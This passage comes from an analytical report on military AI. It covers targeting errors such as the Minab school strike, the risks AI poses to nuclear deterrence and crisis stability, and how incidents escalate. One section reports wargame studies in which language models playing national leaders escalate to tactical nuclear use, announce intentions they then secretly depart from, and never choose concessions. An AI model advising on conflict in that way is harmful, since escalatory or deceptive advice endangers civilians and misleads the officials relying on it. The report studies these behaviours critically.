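In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight successes and a probable ninth. Including the two jets, two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. The board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a theatre full of Patriot batteries, which created millions of chances to misidentify one, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. Iraq's air force did not fly, so in the alert calculation the share of real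 targets among the aircraft was zero and every alert about an aircraft was false.

The board also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training of crews to trust its software, and it recommended more operator involvement. These deaths are strong evidence that a human in the chain may add little protection if the crew has a minute to decide, poor information and instructions to trust the machine. They do not show how trained models fail, because the Patriot followed rules that programmers had written by hand.

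### The school in Minab

The American campaign in Iran is the best-documented use of AI-supported targeting. The campaign's best-documented error came on its first day, 28 February 2026, when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 deaths, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media counted 182.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials have confirmed Maven's role in choosing targets. The school building was once part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, and the school gained public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, according to the legal-affairs site Just Security. Publicly available satellite images showed the change. The American government has not formally accepted responsibility, but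 several outlets have quoted officials confirming that the strike was American, and the head of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American strike.

The best-supported explanation is outdated data. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target information to Central Command, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers reportedly drew up the strike coordinates from that entry without checking it against recent images.

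Other details rest on anonymous sources or second-hand accounts. In a July letter to the Pentagon, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited press reports that an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to two sources who spoke to CNN, senior commanders had also bypassed warnings, for the sake of "expediency", that the intelligence was badly out of date. If this is true, people overrode a correct warning from the software, which is the opposite of automation bias.

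The role of AI is the most disputed part. O'Connor cites media reports that list over-reliance on AI among the causes. Officials on the preliminary inquiry looked into this and thought new technology was an unlikely cause, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a syndicated New York Times article. Defense One (2026) pointed out that early commentary also exaggerated Claude's role.

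*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why the model was probably not at fault. The base was a "deliberate target", which analysts select long before a war, whereas the Pentagon mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. People would have reviewed the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Image software would have compared old and new pictures only if a reviewer had noticed something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison. Albergotti's sources are former officers and unnamed people familiar with the campaign, some of whom may want to protect the technology's reputation. Even so, nobody has publicly produced evidence that a model misidentified the school.

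A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article on a campaigning anti-war site. This second finding is compatible with the old-data explanation, since officers who believed the building was military would have aimed at it. The cause of the error doesn't settle whether their failure to check was a crime.

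AI may still have contributed by speeding up targeting. The first day's 1,000 targets amount to about one every 86 seconds, ten times the pace possible before Maven, according to CSIS. Many people worked in parallel, and analysts had prepared many of the targets years earlier, so 86 seconds is not the time spent reviewing each target. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for checking each target was "exceedingly small". The senators said that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. If so, the shortage of time was partly a choice, and software that can fill a list of 1,000 targets made that choice easier.

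The Pentagon was also slow to study the error. Cohen's sources said that by early July it had not ordered the standard last stage of a damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace that stage, but the Pentagon had not published the investigation's findings by late November. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

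Central Command has since changed the Maven software. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, Maven now reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Maven still can't correct the official database on its own.

### Would tired people do better?

Defenders of military AI argue that it should be compared with exhausted people, who make terrible mistakes. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data correctly showed the airliner climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending as if to attack.

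Albergotti similarly argues that a closer look at satellite pictures, or an internet search, could have prevented the Minab strike, and that software can do both for thousands of buildings without fatigue. This is plausible for narrow, repetitive jobs such as comparing two pictures of the same roof, and the later changes to Maven suggest that Central Command agrees. The claim that AI-supported targeting as a whole makes fewer errors is harder to support. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but nobody has published a comparison of error rates between Maven's targets and those of a human staff with the same data and deadline.

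A lower error rate would also have to make up for the greater number of strikes. Suppose a human staff approves 100 targets a day and gets 1 per cent wrong, which is one error a day. If the staff uses AI to approve 1,000 targets a day and gets only 0.5 per cent wrong, it makes five errors a day. To keep to one error a day, it would have to cut the error rate tenfold, to 0.1 per cent. Faster strikes could still reduce the total harm if they ended the war sooner. The war in Iran offers little support for this so far, since it was still going on nine months after it began.

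In a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kunertova argues instead that military AI adds no new kind of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but that its speed and opacity leave more room for human error. Kunertova still sees people as the weakest part because they are open to deception and bias and may lose skills they hand over to machines. The report draws on desk research, interviews and the same Washington workshop that discussed drones in the Baltic, so its findings are expert judgement rather than measurement.

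The cases mostly support it. A neglected database, crews told to trust a screen and commanders in a hurry are familiar from wars without AI. The case of the Marines in the cardboard box fits less well. People have always fallen for decoys, but a trained model can miss things that no person would miss, and its owner may not know what these are until an enemy finds one. Every headquarters using the same model will also have the same blind spot, whereas a hundred analysts would make different mistakes. Kunertova could fairly answer that ordinary software also has shared flaws, which attackers have exploited for decades.

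Kunertova warns that as AI systems grow more complex, foreign interference becomes difficult to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction. If a drone's detections suddenly go wrong, the cause might be fog, a faulty update or an enemy who has tampered with the training data. Engineers would need to examine the model and its data to find out, and meanwhile the officer on duty would have to decide whether to keep using the drone.

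## Strategic risks: how working systems can weaken deterrence

A system that successfully tracks submarines or finds missile launchers on land can pressure the other side to strike first. How serious this danger is depends on whether such systems could find and destroy enough weapons, and on what each government believes about these systems.

### Crisis stability and the offence-defence balance

A nuclear power can keep its missiles in underground silos, on trucks, on aircraft or on submarines. Satellites found the silos long ago, so silos depend on thick concrete for protection, while trucks and submarines depend on hiding. In a crisis, a truck can leave its base and move between forests and tunnels, and a submarine can stay underwater for months. The weapons that would survive an attack form the second-strike force. Military writers call an attack on these weapons, rather than on cities,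 a counterforce strike.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Suppose a government expects to suffer 100 units of damage in a war if its rival strikes first, and 95 if it strikes first itself. If it waits, it suffers damage only if the rival attacks, so striking first makes sense only if it thinks an attack is more than 95 per cent likely. If a first strike could destroy most of the rival's missiles and cut the government's own damage from 95 to 30, striking first would make sense if it thought an attack was more than 30 per cent likely.

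The rival's government can make the same calculation, and each side's suspicion that the other is making it makes an attack more likely. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, described this "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The calculation leaves out conscience and the hope that a crisis will pass, which are both reasons to wait.

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, explains why it matters. If defending is easier, a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbours. If attacking is easier, the state needs forces that can strike first, and its neighbours have to arm in case it uses them. This is a severe form of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures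 make another feel less safe, so it arms too.

Nuclear weapons complicate the distinction between offence and defence. A missile shield is defensive in the ordinary sense, but it weakens a rival's ability to retaliate. A submarine that can destroy cities makes a crisis more stable, as long as nobody can find it.

### Why AI might make a first strike tempting

The argument has five premises:

1. A nuclear power holds back from attacking because some of the rival's weapons would survive.
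2. Those weapons survive mainly by hiding.
3. AI will let an attacker find nearly all of them at the same time.
4. The attacker can destroy them before they move or fire.
5. The attacker's leaders would accept whatever retaliation remained, or the rival's leaders believe they would.

If all five hold, at least one side has a reason to strike first in a crisis.

Few people dispute that nuclear weapons deter attack if they can survive a first strike. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, call nuclear deterrence central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never entered total war. It is also well supported that the weapons' survival increasingly depends on hiding them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that accurate weapons have made concrete a poor protection, and that better remote sensing is now making nuclear forces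 harder to hide as well.

Whether AI can find the hidden weapons is more sharply disputed. On land, the argument that it can is that many drones and satellites can together watch large areas continuously, while software combines their images with radar and intercepted signals faster than any human staff. Gottemoeller (2021) argues in *The Standstill Conundrum* that sensors everywhere, paired with this kind of analysis, may expose even mobile missiles and submarines.

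At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and use AI to detect submarines amid the background noise. Michael Horowitz considers this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He doubts that submarines will soon become easy to find across the oceans, because underwater drones have little room for batteries and communicate poorly through water, and monitoring even the known passages would take a very large number of sensors.

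Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. A reply to other critics, in a letter published by the American Physical Society, pointed out that at times in the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. This shows that submarines have not always been safe, but it is weaker evidence about today's quieter boats, and the trailing did not lead to a first strike. Horowitz accepts that his own doubts depend on the pace of progress in algorithms, batteries and communications. Algorithms are improving fastest, but they can do little to overcome the limits set by how sound travels in water.

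An attacker could also find a launcher and still fail to destroy it, because the launcher can move before the missile arrives. Suppose the launcher is on a truck that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, and the missile takes 30 minutes to get there. By then the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker would have to keep tracking the truck and correct the missile in flight, or fire from much closer. It would have to do this for every launcher at once while the enemy tried to interfere.

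### A hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding each launcher, a 99 per cent chance of keeping track of it and a 99 per cent chance of hitting it. Multiplying these gives about a 97 per cent chance of destroying any one launcher, so three survive on average. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.97^100, or about 5 per cent, and the attacker would face retaliation about 95 per cent of the time.

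| Case | Missiles that could hit back, on average | Chance of no retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Each launcher destroyed with probability 97% | 3 | 5% |
| Two attacking missiles per launcher | 2 | 13% |
| A missile shield stops half of those fired back | 1.5 | 22% |
| Probability of destruction rises to 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| Shared failure one time in ten, average still 97% | 3 | 81% |
| 300 perfect decoys, 200 attacking missiles | about 52 | almost none |

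Doubling the number of missiles helps an attacker less than adding a missile shield, because a second missile cannot hit a launcher that nobody has found. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. It adds that a desperate state could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, including bombers, coastal torpedoes or smuggling.

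Decoys reduce the share of real launchers that an attacker can destroy. With 300 decoys that look exactly like the 100 launchers, an attacker with 200 missiles can hit only half of the 400 objects, and just over half of the real launchers survive. But if AI learned to tell decoys from launchers, the decoys would no longer protect the launchers, and their owner might not find out in time.

Correlated failures can raise both the chance of complete success and the chance of disaster without changing the average success rate. Suppose an attacker targets 100 launchers. Nine times out of ten, everything works and the attacker destroys each launcher with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The tenth time, something goes wrong everywhere at once, perhaps because the enemy jams the satellites or uses camouflage absent from the model's training data, and the probability falls to about 71 per cent. The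 average is still 97 per cent, but the chance of destroying every launcher is 81 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if failures were independent. In the bad case about 29 launchers survive, whereas with independent failures the chance of ten or more surviving is less than one in a thousand.

AI makes shared failures more plausible, because a single model may interpret the images for every strike and bring the same blind spots to each. A one in ten chance of losing dozens of cities would make a cautious leader hold back, but a leader who already expected an attack might focus on the 81 per cent.

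The calculation covers only one kind of weapon. An attacker would also have to deal with any submarines and bombers, so the size and variety of an arsenal matter. Chernavskikh and Palayer, in a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), expect the main second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, but think smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

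### Fear of a capability that may not exist

In the first row of the table, the attacker faces a 95 per cent chance of retaliation and has good reason to hold back. But the defender might lose 97 of its 100 launchers, and it cannot be sure that the other three would deter the attacker's leaders. The defender also does not know the true success rate. If its analysts put the rate between 50 and 99.9 per cent, a careful government will plan for the high end.

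The attacker could not easily calm this fear even if its tracker were poor, because to prove that the system misses launchers, the attacker would have to show which ones it misses and so reveal what its sensors can see. Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its assured retaliation. A rumour or an exaggerated budget request can also erode that confidence.

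A frightened government could move its launchers out of their bases earlier in a crisis, or let local commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital. It could also adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before the first explosion. Each of these steps protects the weapons but makes a mistake harder to correct. SIPRI thinks worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. These weapons are becoming more autonomous, but China worried about them before it worried about AI, so AI can explain only part of the build-up.

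In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview recorded in November 2025, the two analysts similarly think that AI probably will not end nuclear deterrence but could still spur arms races, encourage riskier postures and shorten response times.

The hiding side can respond in safer ways too. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020), Bracken describes mobile missiles and the search for them as evolving together. Better search leads to better hiding, such as quieter submarines, more tunnels or electronic jamming. The owner of the launchers can also use AI to plan patrols without a pattern or to check its own satellite images for signs that give a launcher away. A trained model that misses a Marine under a cardboard box might also miss a launcher under an unfamiliar roof. But countermeasures take time and money,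 and a poor state with 20 launchers has less of both.

### Less time to decide

AI can also weaken crisis stability by speeding up a conventional war. If one side can find and strike hundreds of targets a day, the other may fear losing its army, headquarters or leaders before it has carefully decided what to do about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this fear could push governments towards launch on warning or delegating launch authority in advance. People under time pressure also rely more on quick, intuitive judgement.

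Conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment, which makes the problem worse. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire either kind of warhead. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite that serves both purposes. The attacker may only want to blind the enemy's conventional forces, but the victim may conclude that someone is disabling its nuclear deterrent.

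How much a shorter timeline matters depends on how a state organises its forces. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would need longer to launch and would have more time to discover that a report was false. In France, Russia and the United States one leader can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision. SIPRI favours several layers of human approval because they give people more chances to catch an error, though each layer also takes time.

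Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it could give leaders more time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to reach its target. Suppose officers need eight minutes to confirm a launch and five to transmit an order, which leaves the leader 17 minutes to decide. If better pattern recognition cut confirmation to three minutes, the leader would have 22. Horowitz takes this possibility seriously, and adds that armed forces want to keep control of their most destructive weapons and have strong reasons to test such systems.

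The benefit is real only if the software is accurate and the government uses the extra minutes to think. Accuracy is hard to establish because there is no large dataset of real nuclear attacks to train on. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a malfunction. An officer who had watched an AI system perform perfectly for ten years might be less willing to report its warning as false.

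Horowitz expects governments that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI, since they have less to gain from speed. Governments that fear losing theirs, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. If so, the states most likely to adopt dangerous systems also have the least time to correct an error.

### False beliefs about who is ahead

Horowitz's framework compares what people believe about a technology with how well it works. In an early period of hype, they expect too much, so automation bias is likely and armed forces may field a system before it is ready. After accidents and disappointments, trust can fall below what the improved technology deserves. During the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though faster-firing ones were already mature. Finally, with experience, people's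 beliefs come to match how well the technology works.

Both kinds of error can weaken deterrence. A government that trusts AI too much could accept a false warning, or take chances in a crisis because it thinks it can see everything. One that trusts AI too little could ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz therefore expects the effect of AI on stability to change over time, with the greatest danger in the period of hype. He notes that a little excess doubt may be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias. His framework organises the possibilities, but he acknowledges that there is almost no evidence yet from nuclear forces.

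Mistaken beliefs about which country is ahead in military AI can lead to war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how such misjudgements of relative strength can have this effect. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and fighting would cost each of them 10. If both think their chances of winning are even, each expects 50 from a war, less the cost of 10, which leaves 40. Both would do better by splitting the territory evenly. But if each believes that its superior AI gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 after costs, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

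AI makes it easy for both sides to be optimistic about winning a war. A general staff sees its own system succeed in exercises but knows little about the rival's, because it can't count software as it counts tanks. A government that tried to correct the rival's optimism by demonstrating its best software would also help the rival copy or defeat it.

Leaders have misjudged new weapons before. In 1914 many European general staffs believed that attack had the advantage, but machine guns and trenches favoured defenders. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this belief the "cult of the offensive" in a 1984 article and argued that it helped cause the war. Historians dispute how much the belief mattered, but if Van Evera is right, a false belief about the offence-defence balance was as harmful as a real offensive advantage could have been.

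### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tried to study AI's effect on crises by having language models play governments. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran invented countries that could negotiate, trade, arm, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and cites a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models. No people played in the 2024 experiment, so it does not support SIPRI's description of it as showing that models escalate more than people.

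*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated a more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention, then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident rule replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

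At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Threats were poor deterrents, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule raised a lesser move to the maximum, although some of the paper's footnotes describe these two cases as choices.

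Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it showed restraint, but won six of its eight games with a time limit. A model that seems cautious in one test may therefore behave very differently in another.

The rules may have produced some of the violence by rewarding escalation. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The rules did not force escalation, though, since GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

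League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tested a similar idea at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players avoided war over a border dispute, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so the researchers don't know which difference from Payne's game mattered.

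Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that training data may be another cause. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down, so models trained on it may have learned the same emphasis. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how human leaders would act.

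*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, is the largest test so far. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, they chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. They chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap could reflect bias or real differences in doctrine, and the study cannot show which.

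This figure is a rate per decision, whereas Payne's 20 out of 21 is a rate per game, so the two do not necessarily conflict. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. Repetition therefore explains a good part of the gap, and the scoring rule, the unfolding crisis and the choice of models may explain the rest.

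The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The language a model reasons in can also affect its answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in a game where the enemy could not retaliate. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

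Few studies compare models with people. Payne cites an earlier exercise about a crisis between the United States and China in which models were more aggressive than national-security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four simulations, most of them about international tensions. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Both students and models chose more severe actions as the exercise went on, but the models mostly justified theirs in terms of cooperation and stability. Students are a poor substitute for cabinet members, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

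These experiments are weak evidence about what real governments would do. Most nuclear powers have said that people will keep control of nuclear use, so a model is more likely to draft options than to choose one. The experiments are better evidence about the quality of those drafts. Two officers who ask the same model the same question may receive different advice without knowing it, unless they compare answers.

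### Cheap drones and the defence

Much of the evidence from the war in Ukraine suggests that cheap drones help defenders. Small drones watch the front almost continuously, so an attacker can rarely gather tanks or troops undetected. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Russia gained roughly 4,000 square kilometres in 2024, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine, according to the Institute for the Study of War, and suffered very heavy losses in doing so.

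If this pattern holds elsewhere, fast adoption could deter wars. With thousands of affordable drones, a small country might make an invader's losses too heavy without building an army that could invade its neighbours. Those neighbours would have little reason to fear the drones, so they might not need to arm in response. This is one of the better arguments for fast adoption, because a country that waits for perfect technology may be invaded while it waits.

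Drones are only one reason the front moves slowly. Mines, trenches and artillery also stop attackers, and both armies have been short of trained soldiers. Ukraine's surprise advance into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 showed that an attacker can still break through a thinly held line. People still pilot most of the drones, so their record is better evidence about cheap weapons than about autonomous ones.

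The balance between attack and defence may also change as the number of drones grows. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks. As both sides invested more, the attacker benefited at first, but past a certain level the advantage moved to the defender. A defender with few drones has to leave gaps where the attacker can concentrate, until it has enough to cover the whole front. If this applies to drones, a country that buys too few might gain little safety from them.

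How far drones can reach matters as much as how many there are. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled short-range drones deep into Russia in trucks and attacked airfields that housed strategic bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. It had also used drones to strike early-warning radar. Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion and had legitimate reasons for these attacks, but the targets belonged to Russia's nuclear forces. SIPRI notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine already listed drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Short-range drones help to deter an invasion, but they can also threaten a second-strike force when trucks carry them close to a bomber base.

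## How a tactical failure can become a crisis between states

In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without permission from Moscow. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, recounts that this nearly triggered American strikes on air-defence sites on the island. Many writers on military AI fear that a machine could cause a similar crisis by mistake. Their argument has four premises:

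1. A system fails in a place where rival forces meet.
2. The rival cannot tell whether the act was an accident or intended.
3. The rival's leaders have little time to find out.
4. They judge that waiting would be worse than responding.

If all four conditions hold, the rival retaliates, and a fault in one machine leads to fighting between states. Otherwise, the incident will probably end with a diplomatic complaint.

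### Failures in contested places

Software errors in armed forces are dangerous when they happen in places such as the South China Sea, the Black Sea or the border between India and Pakistan, where rival forces regularly operate close together. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, notes that drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents in several of these places. Most software errors, however, happen where no rival can see them, as when a supply program orders the wrong part.

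An autonomous system can cause trouble even when it works as programmed. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a human officer can interpret an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can ignore an instruction that no longer makes sense. A machine follows its programming. A patrol boat programmed to fire warning shots at any vessel that comes within 500 metres will also fire them at a rival's boat drifting with a dead engine, and the patrol boat's commander may learn of this only afterwards.

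This premise is probably the best supported of the four. Trained models fail in unfamiliar conditions, and armed forces already send drones to contested areas. Nobody outside those forces knows how often a failure there causes harm.

### Accident or intent

On 9 March 2022, an Indian Air Force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons, but Pakistan did not fire back. The unarmed missile damaged civilian property without killing anyone, according to Gluck (2022) in *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan*.

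The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* describes several conditions that kept the accident from becoming a crisis. Pakistan's armed forces were convinced that the missile carried no warhead, and they left it to India to explain what had happened. India's first response was less helpful, as it stayed silent for more than 24 hours, but its officials later expressed "deep regret" and set up an inquiry. A ceasefire was also holding, and Pakistan was more worried about its border with Afghanistan, and India about its border with China.

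India first blamed a "technical malfunction". Kadidal reports in *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch* that an Indian inquiry then found human error and the air force dismissed three officers. In a 2024 court filing, the air force said that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached to a junction box. Even this simple explanation did not convince everyone. *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, treated the filing as grounds for suspicion. The Pakistani analyst Kazmi considered whether India had launched the missile on purpose to test Pakistan's reaction, and warned that next time Pakistan might launch its own missiles on warning.

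AI could make it harder to prove that an incident was an accident, though it would not have changed the ceasefire or India's regret. Engineers may need weeks to find out why a trained model chose the wrong course, and they might have to show the model to a rival to convince it that the error was real. A government could also blame software for a deliberate probe. Lawfare makes the related point that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. But an autonomous system can record every sensor reading and command, giving a fuller account than a frightened crew could from memory. Those records would help only if the owner shared them quickly and the rival believed they were genuine.

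### Minutes to decide

Leaders have the least time to decide when they receive a warning of nuclear attack. In two well-known Cold War cases, the side that had to decide received a false alarm from its own system, which made its rival appear to be attacking.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because data simulating one had got into the live warning computer. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, found that they had detected no missiles, and identified the alarm as false within minutes.

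The Soviet false alarm came just after midnight on 26 September 1983. A siren sounded in Stanislav Petrov's bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on the screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The system reported five American missiles. Protocol required Petrov to report the attack to his superiors, according to Rodriguez's introduction to a podcast interview with Scharre. Petrov instead reported a malfunction, later explaining that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

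In both cases, people had a second source to check the warning against and just enough time to do so. AI might remove either safeguard. If software combines satellite and radar data into one estimate, the officer may no longer see that the two disagree. Horowitz warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government that fully trusted its warning software could also reduce or remove its watch officers, leaving nobody to doubt an alarm as Petrov did. A government could avoid both problems by keeping the sources separate and using AI as a third check, which would arguably be safer than the systems of 1979 and 1983.

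Conventional forces can face short deadlines too. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law imagines an AI system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land where Poland borders Lithuania. Commanders would have minutes to respond and might rely entirely on the software.

But most border incidents leave more time than this. Pakistan waited more than a day for an explanation and lost nothing by waiting. States do have little time to respond to missile warnings or in the opening hours of an invasion, but the claim that time is short is much less convincing for a single stray drone in peacetime.

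### Waiting or responding

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Iran did this on purpose, so it is evidence only about how leaders respond to a loss. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone," and that a crew would have made a big difference. He also said he had called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due, because the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of a machine. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

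Other governments have reacted similarly. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. These incidents differed in other ways too, so Lin-Greenberg designed wargames in which only the presence of a crew changed.

Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to an invented country shooting down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

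None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three of the other teams did. A colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force, with one officer saying, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, even with only seven teams. If three of the seven would have recommended strikes whichever type of aircraft they had lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. In a survey, 158 American officers also chose milder responses, on average, to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. All the participants were responding on behalf of the United States, and civilian leaders or another country's officers might react differently. Lin-Greenberg adds that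 repeated drone losses could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a state with few drones.

Restraint after the loss of a drone may also encourage attacks. Another wargame by Lin-Greenberg indicated that leaders are more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expect no retaliation. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg's later book describes drones as adding "new rungs on the escalation ladder", so that states can clash without moving on to wider military action.

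This evidence covers only part of the four-premise argument, because it concerns a state that loses a machine. A malfunctioning machine often harms the other side. If a faulty drone kills 20 soldiers across the border, nothing in these wargames suggests that their government would hold back because the drone had no pilot.

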